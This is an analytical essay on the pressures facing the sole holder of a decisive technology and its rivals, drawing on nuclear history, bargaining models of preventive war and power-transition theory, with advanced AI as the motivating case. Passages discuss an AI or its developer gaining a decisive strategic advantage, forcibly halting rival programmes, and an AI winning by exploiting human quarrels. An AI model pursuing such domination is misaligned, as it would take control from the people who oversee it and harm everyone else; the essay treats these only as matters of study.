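# Sole control of a decisive technology: the pressures on its holder and its rivals

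## What makes a technology decisive, and what does it mean to be its only holder?

A decisive technology is a capability that lets its user settle a military or economic contest against the opponents and countermeasures of its time. When only one state, company or group has such a technology, that actor is the *holder*, and its *rivals* are all the actors whose position it could damage by using the technology. Strategists began to write about this situation in earnest in 1945, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have revived the subject because some of them expect the first developer of a sufficiently advanced system to become the sole holder of a decisive technology.

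The holder may want to act before its advantage runs out. Rivals may want to act before the advantage is complete, and people inside the holding organisation may compete to control the technology. Much depends on how long the holder has *exclusivity*, meaning that only it can use the technology. Exclusivity ends when a second actor has a working equivalent, usually through *diffusion*, the spread of a technology by invention, imitation, theft, trade or the movement of people. A holder can also choose *restraint*, a policy of not using its advantage to threaten its rivals' survival.

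### Decisive against whom?

Whether a technology is decisive depends on whom it is used against. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The economist Schelling similarly wrote about force in general in *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), arguing that a country with enough strength can take what it wants, and that how much is enough depends on the opponent.

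The Spanish conquests in sixteenth-century America show how hard it can be to say what decided a conflict. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion for readers of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant pointed out that a few hundred men with superior technology had brought down a large empire twice, first under Cortés and then under Pizarro. Others answered that the Spaniards carried diseases to which their opponents had no immunity, took leaders hostage and recruited many local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the allies don't undermine the example, since an AI might also win by exploiting other people's quarrels. He is probably right about the allies, but the diseases are a stronger objection, because nobody chose to use them and the Spaniards might have lost the war without them, even if the same weapons had won them battles.

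Countermeasures include the ability to retaliate. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had called the atomic bomb a weapon for aggressors. The strategist Bernard Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, replied that this was true only if the attacker had no retaliation to fear. He thought a good chance of retaliation, or the belief that there was one, would be enough. The same condition applies to any new weapon today. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of racing to build superhuman AI, such a system would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. To do that, a holder has to defeat at least one of the conditions that the blogger pimpale lists in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*: leaders must survive and be willing to order a second strike, enough weapons must survive to carry it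 out, and the damage must matter to the attacker.

To be decisive, a weapon must also exist in sufficient quantity and be able to reach its targets. Brodie insisted that the relative position of two states depended on far more than their number of bombs, including where they had deployed them, how well their populations could withstand an attack, and above all what vehicles they had for delivery. Vehicles mattered most because in 1946 only aircraft could carry a bomb further than about 200 miles. A later essay from the Hoover Institution objects that even Brodie's volume extrapolated too much from two flimsy cities that had taken no precautions, and that a 20-kiloton bomb may do little damage to a hardened target. As pimpale notes, new weapons can also take a great deal of energy and experiment to build, fit badly into existing forces, and fail when soldiers first try them in the field.

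### Destroying and ruling

Schelling distinguishes brute force from the power to hurt. Brute force seizes, holds, disarms or expels. It has to overcome the opponent's strength, and it achieves something only when used. The power to hurt influences the opponent's choices, and it is most effective when held in reserve, because the victim responds to pain he can still avoid. Two countries may each be able to hurt the other terribly even when their armies cancel each other out and neither can take anything.

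A weapon that can destroy cities gives its holder great power to hurt but perhaps little ability to conquer. Schelling thought that the United States could obviously destroy a large part of Russia, but that it almost certainly could not occupy the country and use its economy, except by threatening disaster to gain compliance.

Brute force can accomplish only what requires no collaboration, and ruling needs people who keep the farms and power stations running. A holder that wants to rule therefore has to coerce. Coercion works only if the victim understands what the holder wants, expects pain if he refuses and, just as important, expects to be spared if he complies. The interests of the two sides also cannot be wholly opposed. A holder whose rivals expect destruction whatever they do therefore cannot coerce them, however strong it is.

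Domination also requires more than destruction. The EA Forum entry suggests that the dominant actor may need to be safe from future attacks as well as existing ones. A weapon that killed everybody, including its user, would give no one an advantage.

### Economic decisiveness

An actor can win an economic contest without harming anyone by controlling an input that everyone else needs and setting the terms of access. Its leverage depends on how badly buyers need the input, whether they can find a substitute, and how long their stocks will last while they look. A sole supplier has less leverage when buyers have an alternative. China alone made silk for more than two thousand years, and Romans paid high prices for the cloth, but they could have worn wool. The machines that make advanced computer chips are a better candidate for a decisive technology, and a general substitute for labour would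 be a stronger one still. The blogger thezvi argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI could do most or all work, how much of it an actor could run would become a prime determinant of economic power, even without full strategic dominance.

Economic dominance is fragile when others control military force. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part in KatjaGrace's discussion, thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to begin stealing the world's resources unpunished. The scale of the task supports his view. The discussion started from a team with a billion-dollar budget. Christiano observed that if the team became 1,000 times as productive, it would be smaller than the world's militaries, and at 10,000 times it would still account for only a modest fraction of world output.

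Christiano did allow for one exception, in which the importance of different resources changes abruptly and a company that had 0.01% of the world's resources by value finds itself with 90%. He thought such a jump was not very likely, and even less likely if people expected it.

### The only holder, or merely the leader?

The holder of a technology loses sole control when a rival gets its first working copy, but may keep its advantage. The rival may have only a few copies, or no way to deliver them. Brodie described how one side in an air war can fly almost undisturbed over enemy territory while largely keeping the enemy out of its own. A lead can also stop mattering while the rival is still behind. Brodie thought that once two countries can each wreck the other, it makes relatively little difference that one has more bombs.

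How much a head start matters depends on how fast the technology improves. A six-month lead matters far more if the important gains arrive within weeks than if they take decades. In pimpale's account, a sudden leap in AI would leave the first developer far ahead of everyone, while improvement over months or years could leave several projects advancing together with no massive gap between them. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

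It also matters whether others know that the monopoly exists. Brodie feared a concealed monopoly more than an open one. He imagined that states had agreed to suppress the bomb but one had secretly kept it, perhaps with no aggressive plan and only because it feared that others were cheating too. He called this one of the most disastrous situations imaginable for world peace.

### Decisive strategic advantage and singleton

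Two of Bostrom's terms recur in the recent literature, and writers often shift from one to the other. The older is "singleton", which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. He uses it for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

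Bostrom's concept of a singleton is broader than world government. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that everyone adopted and enforced. All of these could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. He stresses the danger that if it turns bad, the whole civilisation turns bad with it, because no flourishing neighbour remains to overtake it or take in its emigrants.

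The term *decisive strategic advantage* comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". A technology can be decisive while giving its holder far less power than that, because it only has to settle one contest.

The advantage is one actor's position relative to the others, while a singleton is an arrangement of the whole world, and either can exist without the other. A holder might leave the advantage unused because of the cost, out of conscience, or because its own members do not trust each other with the result. A singleton might form by agreement or through a slow convergence of values, without any actor ever being dominant. The two are also likely to differ in duration, because an advantage may last only until somebody catches up, while Bostrom thinks a singleton could remain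 stable forever.

Most of the worry is about how the advantage could lead to the singleton. Bostrom's earlier text describes an agency with a decisive lead using its superiority to stop others from catching up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) applies the idea to the first developer of superintelligence, which could forcibly stop all other AI programmes and so make its dominance permanent.

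Later authors have tried to make the definition easier to apply. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents, a test that hardly any power in history would pass. pimpale requires only that an actor be able to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own, and have the plausible political will to do so. On this view, a pathogen that killed 99% of humanity and spared a chosen few might give a decisive strategic advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy. Including political will makes some sense, because a threat that nobody believes gives little leverage. But whether a holder able to dominate would actually do so is a hard question, and the definition should leave it open, as Bostrom's does.

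### Three pressures, and their counterparts among rivals

A holder that expects its exclusivity to end has a reason to use the technology before then. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the choice facing a state that has nuclear weapons and knows its rival will have them next year: it can strike and win, or give up its advantage and live through a cold war. Acting becomes more tempting as winning requires less harm, and the same blog suggests that superintelligence might offer a bloodless change of regime. Uncertainty is another reason to act early, according to pimpale, because an actor that lets its first workable opportunity pass may never get another as good. A rival that learns its opponent will have the weapon next year is also under pressure to act before then, and can surrender or try some desperate gambit to destroy the programme. Both sides could also bargain,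 which these lists of options leave out.

The holder must also resist challengers who might take its position away, including hostile states and coalitions and, where the holder is a company, its own government. It can guard its sites, buy allies, issue threats or attack. Rivals must in turn resist the holder, and they have some of the same means. As pimpale summarises *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on deterrence between AI powers, countries that believe a decisive strategic advantage is possible will have strong reasons to attack the leading project, with computer code or explosives, before it succeeds. The holder's precautions against such an attack may look to everyone else like preparations for domination.

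The holder has an interest in slowing the technology's spread. It can keep secrets, restrict exports, negotiate a ban on further production or, at the extreme, sabotage the work of others. Rivals try to speed the spread up by spying, copying, hiring away engineers and funding their own programmes. Knowing that the technology works also helps them, as it helped other navies after Britain built the battleship *Dreadnought*.

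These pressures conflict. Using a technology, or even threatening to use it, reveals that it exists. Some capabilities, such as a nuclear arsenal, remain threatening even when rivals know all about them. Others, such as a hidden swarm of drones, lose their value once opponents know what to look for. In pimpale's view, covert capabilities like these tend to do more harm because their owner can benefit from them only by using them.

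### Preventive attacks and some terms from game theory

A state launches a *preventive* attack to stop a future shift in power, and a *pre-emptive* attack to counter a strike it believes is imminent. The pressures on a sole holder and its rivals are mostly preventive, since what each side fears is months or years away. Governments tend to blur the difference, partly because most lawyers regard a preventive war without United Nations approval as illegal. Israeli officials, for instance, described their attack on Iran in June 2025 as pre-emptive, although its purpose was to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

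The remaining terms come from game theory. A *payoff* is what an outcome is worth to a player after costs. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. In a *coordination game*, each player's best choice depends on what it expects the others to choose, so there can be more than one equilibrium. For example, each rival's best choice may be to resist the holder if it expects the other rivals to resist, but to give in if it expects them to give in. A *commitment problem* exists when a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one side will later have reason to break it. For example, a challenger that is about to catch up with the holder can promise to show restraint afterwards, and may even mean it, but by then the holder will have lost the means to enforce the promise.

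## Why can a shift in power lead to a war that leaves both sides worse off?

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the division the war would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked what stops rational governments from reaching such an agreement.

He illustrates the puzzle with two players who have $100 to divide. If they agree on a split, they keep the money. Otherwise they can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the $100. War is then worth $30 to each player, so both do better with any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31. Unequal strength shifts this range but doesn't eliminate it. If one player has an 80% chance of winning, that player expects $60 from war and the opponent expects $0, so any split that gives the stronger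 player between $60 and $100 is better for both than war.

Several familiar explanations of war don't answer Fearon's question. A strong state may expect to gain by fighting, but it could get the same gain through a settlement. The lack of a world government allows states to use force but doesn't prevent them from settling. Even fear of a growing rival isn't enough by itself, because the rival has a strong incentive to offer concessions while it is still weak.

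Fearon finds two explanations more convincing. The first is that governments have private information about their own strength or resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew much more about both armies, but it could not easily correct the Russians' mistake, because they had no reason to believe a boast and explaining the Japanese plan would have helped them defeat it.

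Better information does not always lead to peace, however. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain became readier to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain about what Hitler wanted. He therefore concentrates on Fearon's second explanation, the commitment problem, and assumes that both sides know everything relevant about each other. He also treats disputes over indivisible prizes as commitment problems. Two states could settle such a dispute by a lottery with the same odds as the war and none of the destruction, but they have no way to make the loser accept the result.

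### How a good bargain fails

In a simple version of the argument, two states divide benefits worth 1 each year. They value a benefit next year at *d* times the same benefit now, where *d* is the discount factor. A war destroys a share *k* of each year's benefits from then on, and the winner permanently takes the rest. One state is declining, so it would win a war with probability *p* this year but with a lower probability *q* from next year onwards.

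Take *d* = 0.9, *k* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.6. The whole flow, added up over all future years, is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 today, and a war would reduce that to 8. The declining side expects 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 from fighting and the rising side expects 3.2, so peace leaves them 2 more to share. Both sides would do better than war under a permanent deal that gives the declining side anything between 0.48 and 0.68 of each year's flow.

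Suppose the two sides agree that the declining side will get 0.55 a year, and suppose that its chance of victory will fall to 0.3 next year. Fighting will then be worth only 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 to it, so the rising side will be able to prevent a war by offering just 0.24 a year. Both sides can foresee this. The most the rising side can give now is the whole of this year's flow, which is 1, and the declining side's position next year is worth 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.16 today. The total of 3.16 is less than the 4.8 that fighting at once is worth, so the declining side attacks. Yet a lasting deal at 0.55 would have been worth 5.5 to the declining side and 4.5 to the rising side.

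The general rule follows from the same comparison. War now is worth *p*(1 − *k*)/(1 − *d*) to the declining side. Peace is worth at most 1 + *dq*(1 − *k*)/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both by 1 − *d* and rearranging shows that it fights if

(*p* − *dq*)(1 − *k*) > 1 − *d*

With these numbers, war follows whenever *q* is below about 0.53. A sudden loss of little more than seven percentage points is enough.

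In this account, neither side is lying or unusually greedy. Fearon stresses that the two sides understand each other perfectly and would both like to avoid the cost of war. The declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once it is weaker, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. He gives the example of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Even if Iraq had then conquered Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but its control of so much oil would have given it a great deal of bargaining power.

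The declining side also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining position would not collapse and it would have less reason to fight now. But next year, fighting will be worth so little to it that giving in will be the better choice.

### Speed, destruction and who sets the terms

The problem arises because the rising side can't give the declining side enough before the shift happens. If the fall from 0.6 to 0.3 took six years, at five points a year, the declining side would never fight with these numbers. The rising side could keep it content by giving it 0.84 of the flow in the first year and less in later years. If the whole shift took about five weeks, the rising side could offer only five weeks' flow as compensation. The discount factor for so short a period is about 0.99, and war would follow if *q* were below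 about 0.59, just under the starting value of 0.6.

A rising state could get around this limit by giving up something that lasts longer than one year's benefits. Fearon reads the old European practice of "compensation" this way, since a state that gained territory let others make matching gains, which reduced their reasons for a preventive attack. The equivalent for a decisive technology would be a share in the technology. But whoever receives a source of power can use it to demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it did not trust Stalin to stop there.

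How much a war would destroy matters at least as much as the size of the shift. With *k* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, the left side of the inequality is only 0.051, below the 0.1 on the right. The declining side stays at peace although its chance of winning is about to fall from 0.6 to 0.1. Retaliation restrains a preventive attack in this way because a war that ruins the winner isn't worth starting, even for a state that will soon be unable to win one. With *p* at 0.6, once *k* exceeds about 0.83, the declining side stays at peace however low *q* falls.

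The inequality also depends on an assumption that is easy to overlook. It lets the rising side make the offers, as in Fearon's model, so the rising side pockets everything that peace saves. In Powell's example of preventive war the declining side makes them. It then keeps what peace saves even after it has become weaker, and fights only if

(1 − *k*)(*p* + *d*(1 − *q*)) > 1

With the same numbers, this requires *q* to be below about 0.28, a much larger fall. The two versions give different answers for the case above, where *q* is 0.3.

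| Chance of winning now (*p*) | Chance later (*q*) | Share destroyed (*k*) | Rising side makes the offers | Declining side makes the offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.2 | Peace | Peace |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | War | Peace |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | War | War |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Peace | Peace |

The two thresholds for *q* are *k*/(1 − *k*) apart, or 25 points here, however patient the states are. As *d* approaches 1, any sudden fall leads to war in the first version, while war in the second still requires a fall of more than 25 points. Powell finds a similar contrast when states bargain over strategic territory, but thinks such a large jump is less plausible there. A river or a mountain pass rarely changes the odds that much, but a decisive technology might well do so, so the theory probably fits this subject better than it fits most border disputes.

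How the two sides divide the flow in peacetime also depends on who makes the offers. In the last row of the table, the declining side gets 1% of each year's flow if its opponent makes the offers and 91% if it makes them itself. The threat of retaliation makes war unattractive to both sides, but it doesn't determine which of them will give way.

Powell extends the same reasoning to pre-emptive attacks. A state that keeps negotiating instead of striking first gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. If war destroys 20% of the value of what is in dispute, and striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points, then under any peaceful division at least one side would gain by attacking. Fearon doubts that governments are often in such an extreme position. Europe's leaders overestimated the advantage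 of striking first in 1914, but they had been at peace with the same weapons until that July.

### The rival's choice and the holder's choice

The inequality applies to a rival that expects another state to become the holder. The rival is then the declining side, and if the technology is decisive, *q* is close to zero. With *k* at 0.2, the rival fights whenever its present chance of winning is above 0.125, because even that chance is better than a future with no bargaining power. If the rival makes the offers, it needs a chance of about 0.35, which is still well below even odds.

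These figures apply only if the future holder can do little damage in the meantime. If it already has a nuclear arsenal that would survive the attack, *k* may be nearer 0.9, and even a rival certain of victory would gain nothing by fighting. A preventive attack is therefore most likely when the future holder is still weak in ordinary weapons, or when the rival thinks it can act without provoking full retaliation.

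A strike on laboratories or factories might meet that condition, but the war in the model ends with one side taking everything, whereas a strike would probably only delay the programme. The rival would then face the same decision a few years later against a better-prepared opponent. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) make a related objection that the theory as a whole doesn't explain how fighting can solve a commitment problem unless one side is wiped out. This gap is serious because attacks short of total war are more likely between well-armed states.

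Once the technology exists, the positions reverse. The holder becomes the declining side, because its advantage will shrink when a second actor has a working equivalent. Suppose the holder would win a war with probability 0.9 today and 0.5 once it loses sole control. With *k* at 0.2, both versions of the inequality predict war. When the rival makes the offers, the holder attacks unless it expects its chance of winning to stay above about 0.86.

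But a second arsenal also makes later wars more destructive, so *k* should rise when the holder loses sole control. This can increase the holder's temptation to act early, while war is less destructive, even though neither side will want to fight later. A war now gives the holder the equivalent of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of each year's flow. If it receives the whole flow this year and expects a cold war in which each side keeps half from then on, peace is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The holder would prefer peace only if it expected to keep more than about 69% of the flow after its rival caught up.

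Actual holders have been more patient than this, most obviously the United States between 1945 and 1949. One reason may be that *k* measures the cost of war relative to the value of winning. Fearon notes that in such models, two states with little to take from each other therefore face a high cost even if neither would suffer much damage. A holder that does not want to rule its rival gains little by defeating it. The holder may also count the deaths of its rival's people as a cost, which the arithmetic above leaves out.

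Powell describes another reason to fight, which doesn't require any shift in power. States must pay every year for the forces that deter an attack, and a war might end that expense. If two patient states together spend 15% of their resources on arms indefinitely, and a war would destroy only 10%, at least one of them would rather fight. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union, if it continued indefinitely, would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

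### Act now or wait a year?

A holder that intends to use its technology also has to decide when. Waiting gives it time to build more weapons, train people to use them and fix whatever fails in tests, but a rival may catch up in the meantime.

Suppose the holder can make one attempt, which would succeed with probability 0.3 today and 0.5 in a year. If a rival gets a working equivalent first, the attempt will fail. If the risk of that happening within the year is 0.25, waiting gives a 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 chance of success, which is better than 0.3. If the risk is 0.5, waiting gives only a 0.25 chance, so the holder does better to act now. The two choices are equal at a risk of 0.4.

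Small changes in the assumptions move this threshold. A holder that discounts next year's success at 0.9 should wait only if the yearly risk of losing exclusivity is below one third. If the attempt would still have a 0.1 chance of success after the rival had caught up, waiting is better up to a risk of one half. The result is quite sensitive to this risk, which the holder has to estimate from what it knows of other people's programmes.

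The decision also depends on how bad failure would be. If failure would be as bad for the holder as success would be good, acting with a 0.3 chance of success has a negative expected value, and even a 0.5 chance has an expected value of zero. Such a holder shouldn't act now, whatever the risk of losing its exclusivity. pimpale's warning that a first workable opportunity may never return is a reason to act early only when the opportunity is worth taking.

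Catching up is the rivals' best long-run protection, but trying to do so can unintentionally bring the attack forward. If they speed up their programmes and the yearly risk rises from 0.25 to 0.5, a holder that would have waited now prefers to attack. Rivals therefore have a reason to hide their efforts to catch up.

### Secret programmes

Much of the theory treats shifts in power as something that happens to states, like economic growth. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) objects that most large and rapid shifts come from deliberate military investments. A state can forgo such an investment if it expects to be attacked for making it.

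Debs and Monteiro find that peace prevails when everyone can see who is investing, because the threat of a preventive war deters states from arming. In the earlier example, the settlement gives the declining side 0.55 a year and the other side a total of 4.5 over time. If the other side openly begins a weapons programme that would cut its opponent's chance of victory from 0.6 to 0.3, the opponent attacks before the weapons are ready. The side that tried to arm can then expect only 3.2, so it does better not to start the programme.

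Secrecy removes this restraint. A state that can arm unobserved may hope to present the others with a finished weapon. Knowing this, they may attack without conclusive evidence of a programme. In the same example, a settlement at 0.55 is worth 5.5 to the watching state if its opponent is not arming. If the opponent is secretly arming, the settlement is worth only 2.71, made up of 0.55 this year and 2.16 for everything afterwards. War is worth 4.8. The watching state therefore attacks once it puts the chance of a secret programme at about one in four. At that level of suspicion, about three in four such attacks would hit a state that was not arming.

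Cheaper war makes mistakes of this kind more likely. If fighting destroyed 10% of the value instead of 20%, the watching state would attack on a suspicion of only about 4%. (The calculation holds the level of suspicion fixed, whereas in Debs and Monteiro's model the state under suspicion also chooses whether to arm.)

The size of the shift matters to the state considering arming as well as to its opponent. In their online appendix, Debs and Monteiro compare the cost of the investment with the discounted improvement in what the state could expect from a war. Arming isn't worthwhile, even in secret, if the cost equals or exceeds that improvement. In the running example the improvement is worth 2.16, so a programme that cost more than about two years of the whole disputed flow would not be worth starting. A decisive technology promises a much larger improvement, so a high cost alone is unlikely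 to deter others.

Debs and Monteiro apply their model to the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, which the United States justified by citing weapons programmes that inspectors could not find afterwards. In a reply on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, a writer who had published an earlier article on that war identifies the delay between investment and usable weapons as the model's key innovation, because the delay gives the other side time for a preventive attack. If a technology moved from laboratory to use in a few weeks, a nervous rival would have little time to attack after discovering it, and would have to act on suspicion or not at all.

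### What the results depend on

These models treat each state as a single decision-maker that bears all the costs of war and receives all the benefits. Powell shows that without this assumption, a government may choose a war that leaves its country worse off, even when the international balance of power hasn't changed. Suppose that whichever party governs must give the other 10% of whatever the country has. The current government has a 50% chance of staying in power if it makes peace, and a 90% chance if it fights and wins. The country would win with probability 0.6, and war would destroy 20% of the prize. The enemy would concede up to 0.68 of the prize to avoid fighting, but the government's expected share of that is only 0.34, against about 0.39 from war, so it fights. The opposition would promise the government a larger share in return for peace, but could not be trusted to keep that promise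 once in office.

The same thing could happen in a company that holds a decisive technology if its directors expect to lose control of it by sharing it. Fearon's conclusion that a better bargain exists would still be true of the company as a whole, but it would be a poor basis for predicting what the directors would choose.

The other large assumption is that both sides know the odds. Fearon thinks that two fully rational governments with the same information would agree on them, but he concedes that real analysts with the same information may disagree because war is complicated. They are especially likely to disagree about a weapon that nobody has used. If each side overestimates its chances, the bargaining range can disappear without any shift in power. For example, two players who both feel sure of winning the $100 will each refuse less than $80.

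Uncertainty about a hidden programme can provoke a preventive attack, but doubts about the technology itself can make one less likely. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that rivals of the United States may doubt whether a decisive advantage from AI is possible, whether the United States is about to get it, and whether it would last. Each doubt raises the *q* that the rival expects, which weakens its reason to fight.

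The exact thresholds are not very reliable, because they depend on the discount rate and on which side makes the offers. In both versions, though, war becomes more likely as the expected loss of power becomes larger or faster, and as fighting becomes less damaging.

Ordinary arms spending provides only a weak test of this. *Military Spending and War* covers 75 years of armed conflicts and defence budgets in many countries. It found that increases in spending had no effect on the risk of conflict in the short run and slightly reduced it in the long run. Most of those increases were presumably too small or too slow to produce the shifts that worry Powell, but the finding is evidence against the idea that any military build-up provokes an attack.

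The theory is less informative about individual wars. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Fearon claims only a partial role for preventive motives in 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing power, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise to behave moderately in the Balkans once Russia was stronger. But the German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, and Fearon thinks the fear of decline mainly made them more willing to risk a war.

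## What does power-transition theory predict when one side gains a decisive technology?

The bargaining models apply to any two states with something to divide. Power-transition theory covers only the strongest states and is meant to predict which of them will fight and when. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set it out in *World Politics* (1958). He rejected the older balance-of-power view, that states are safe when none of them is much stronger than the rest, and thought that equal power made war more likely.

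He pictured the world's states as a pyramid. At the top is the dominant power, which built the existing international order and benefits from it most. Just below are the other great powers. Some are content with their share, but others grew strong only after the dominant power and its friends had divided up the benefits, and they usually receive little. A *challenger* is a dissatisfied state strong enough to compete for the top place. War becomes likely when a challenger nears *parity*, which later researchers in this tradition set at 80% of the dominant power's strength, according to a roundtable by DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020) in *H-Diplo*. Before then, the challenger is too weak to fight, and the dominant power doesn't want to because the order already suits it.

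Organski traced national power to population, productivity and a government's ability to draw on both, all of which change slowly. If a challenger's strength relative to the leader rises by 3% a year, it needs about 23 years to climb from 40% to 80%, and another 15 to reach the point where the old leader has only 80% of the challenger's strength. The dangerous period is therefore long, and both governments can anticipate it.

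### Four wars and sixteen rivalries

In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Kugler tested the theory on the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars, measuring power by gross national product. They compared twenty pairings of leading states over successive periods, some of them peaceful. One country overtook the other in ten of these pairings, and five of those ten led to war. None of the other ten led to war, even the six in which the two countries were about equal in power.

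If the five violent pairings had been distributed at random among the twenty, the chance of all five falling among the overtakings would have been about 1.6%. That figure makes the evidence for the theory look stronger than it is, because the five pairings come from only four wars, so at least two of them belong to the same war and are not independent.

In *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, the political scientist Steve Chan (2021) criticizes Organski and Kugler for starting with wars and looking for transitions around them, without asking how often transitions pass peacefully. The five peaceful overtakings are a partial answer to this criticism. His objection to their choice of countries is more damaging. They did not count the United States as a contender even in 1938, which excludes the peaceful transition from Britain to the United States, the only change at the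 very top since 1815 in Chan's view. Their choice also makes both world wars contests between Germany and Britain, although American strength was decisive in the first.

Jack Levy, who contributed to the roundtable by DiCicco and colleagues, thinks the theory can accommodate the Anglo-American case. The United States was arguably satisfied with the existing order and wanted only a larger share of it. But this defence needs a way to measure satisfaction that doesn't depend on whether a war followed. Otherwise, it's too easy to explain any peaceful transition by calling the challenger satisfied. Researchers have tried using the similarity of states' alliances and the interest rates at which states can borrow, but have not agreed on either measure.

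A better-known version of the argument is Graham Allison's "Thucydides's Trap", named after the Greek historian who attributed the war between Athens and Sparta to Spartan fear of Athenian growth. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, which Allison used for his book *Destined for War* (2017), lists sixteen rivalries since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. A companion page, *Resources and Methodology*, says the researchers looked for every such rivalry since 1500, identified them from standard histories, and counted as war any conflict that killed at least 1,000 people a year. It also says there is no agreed measure of national power.

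Without such a measure, the list depends on which rivalries historians chose to write about, and they have probably written more about the ones that ended in war. Chan names nine peaceful economic overtakings that the list omits: Germany passed Russia, Japan passed Britain, France and Germany, and China has since passed all five. Adding them would lower the share of wars from 75% to 48%. This shows how much the percentage depends on the selection, though 48% isn't a better estimate, since Chan also names missing wars, such as the one between Spain and the United States in 1898. Hanania points out in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* that Allison acknowledges his cases might not withstand statistical scrutiny.

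### Who starts the war?

The rising power began some of Allison's twelve wars, and the established power began others. France, the leading land power in western Europe in the 1520s, had its allies invade Habsburg lands because its king feared the Habsburgs' growth. In 1630 Sweden, the rising power, landed an army in Germany. Organski's theory fits the Swedish war much better than the French one.

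Other theorists focus on the declining leader. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin argued that the cost of staying dominant tends to grow faster than the leader's ability to pay for it, while other states catch up. The leader can cut its commitments or look for new resources, but Gilpin thought the most attractive response was to weaken the challenger by war while the leader still had the military advantage. Dale Copeland went further in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), arguing that the state that starts a major war is usually a dominant military power that expects a deep decline. Where there are several great powers, that state must be strong enough to face all the others together.

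Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, gives an account of the preventive motive's strength that is close to Powell's inequality but also counts the likelihood of a later war. Levy adds that a state with an enormous advantage over a weak opponent feels little immediate threat, even if the opponent is growing. The holder of a decisive technology may therefore feel secure for most of the time it has sole control and become dangerous near the end, when a rival's programme is close to success. This can happen even if the rival is not about to overtake it in general strength. Israel attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor in the early 1980s because an Iraqi bomb would have mattered regardless of the size of either country's economy.

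All four of Organski and Kugler's wars can also be read as preventive wars, driven by a state's fear of decline. Chan, citing Copeland, describes the German attacks on Russia in 1914 and the Soviet Union in 1941 as preventive wars by a stronger state against a growing one. Levy suggests that both sides in the Franco-Prussian War may have feared decline, France because of Prussia's growth and Prussia because of French army reforms. Japan may have attacked Russia in 1904 partly because it feared the completion of the Russian railway in Manchuria. If both theories can explain the same wars, counting the wars that occur around the time one state overtakes another can't show which theory is right.

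Which side attacked first is limited evidence of whether a war was preventive. A declining state can provoke its rival into the first move, and an ordinary aggressor can claim to be acting preventively. During the crisis of July 1914, the German chancellor, Bethmann-Hollweg, insisted that Russia must mobilise first because he was concerned about how England and the German Social Democrats would react. Levy concludes that behaviour alone doesn't reveal the motive and that historians have to examine what the leaders wanted.

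The two accounts predict different evidence in the historical record. The leaders of a declining power should be discussing the date after which victory will be impossible, and their war aims should include destroying the sources of the rival's growth. A dissatisfied challenger's leaders should be discussing the territory, trade or status that others deny them, and a generous offer should reduce their interest in war. Such an offer wouldn't reassure a declining power's leaders, because they fear the rival's future strength.

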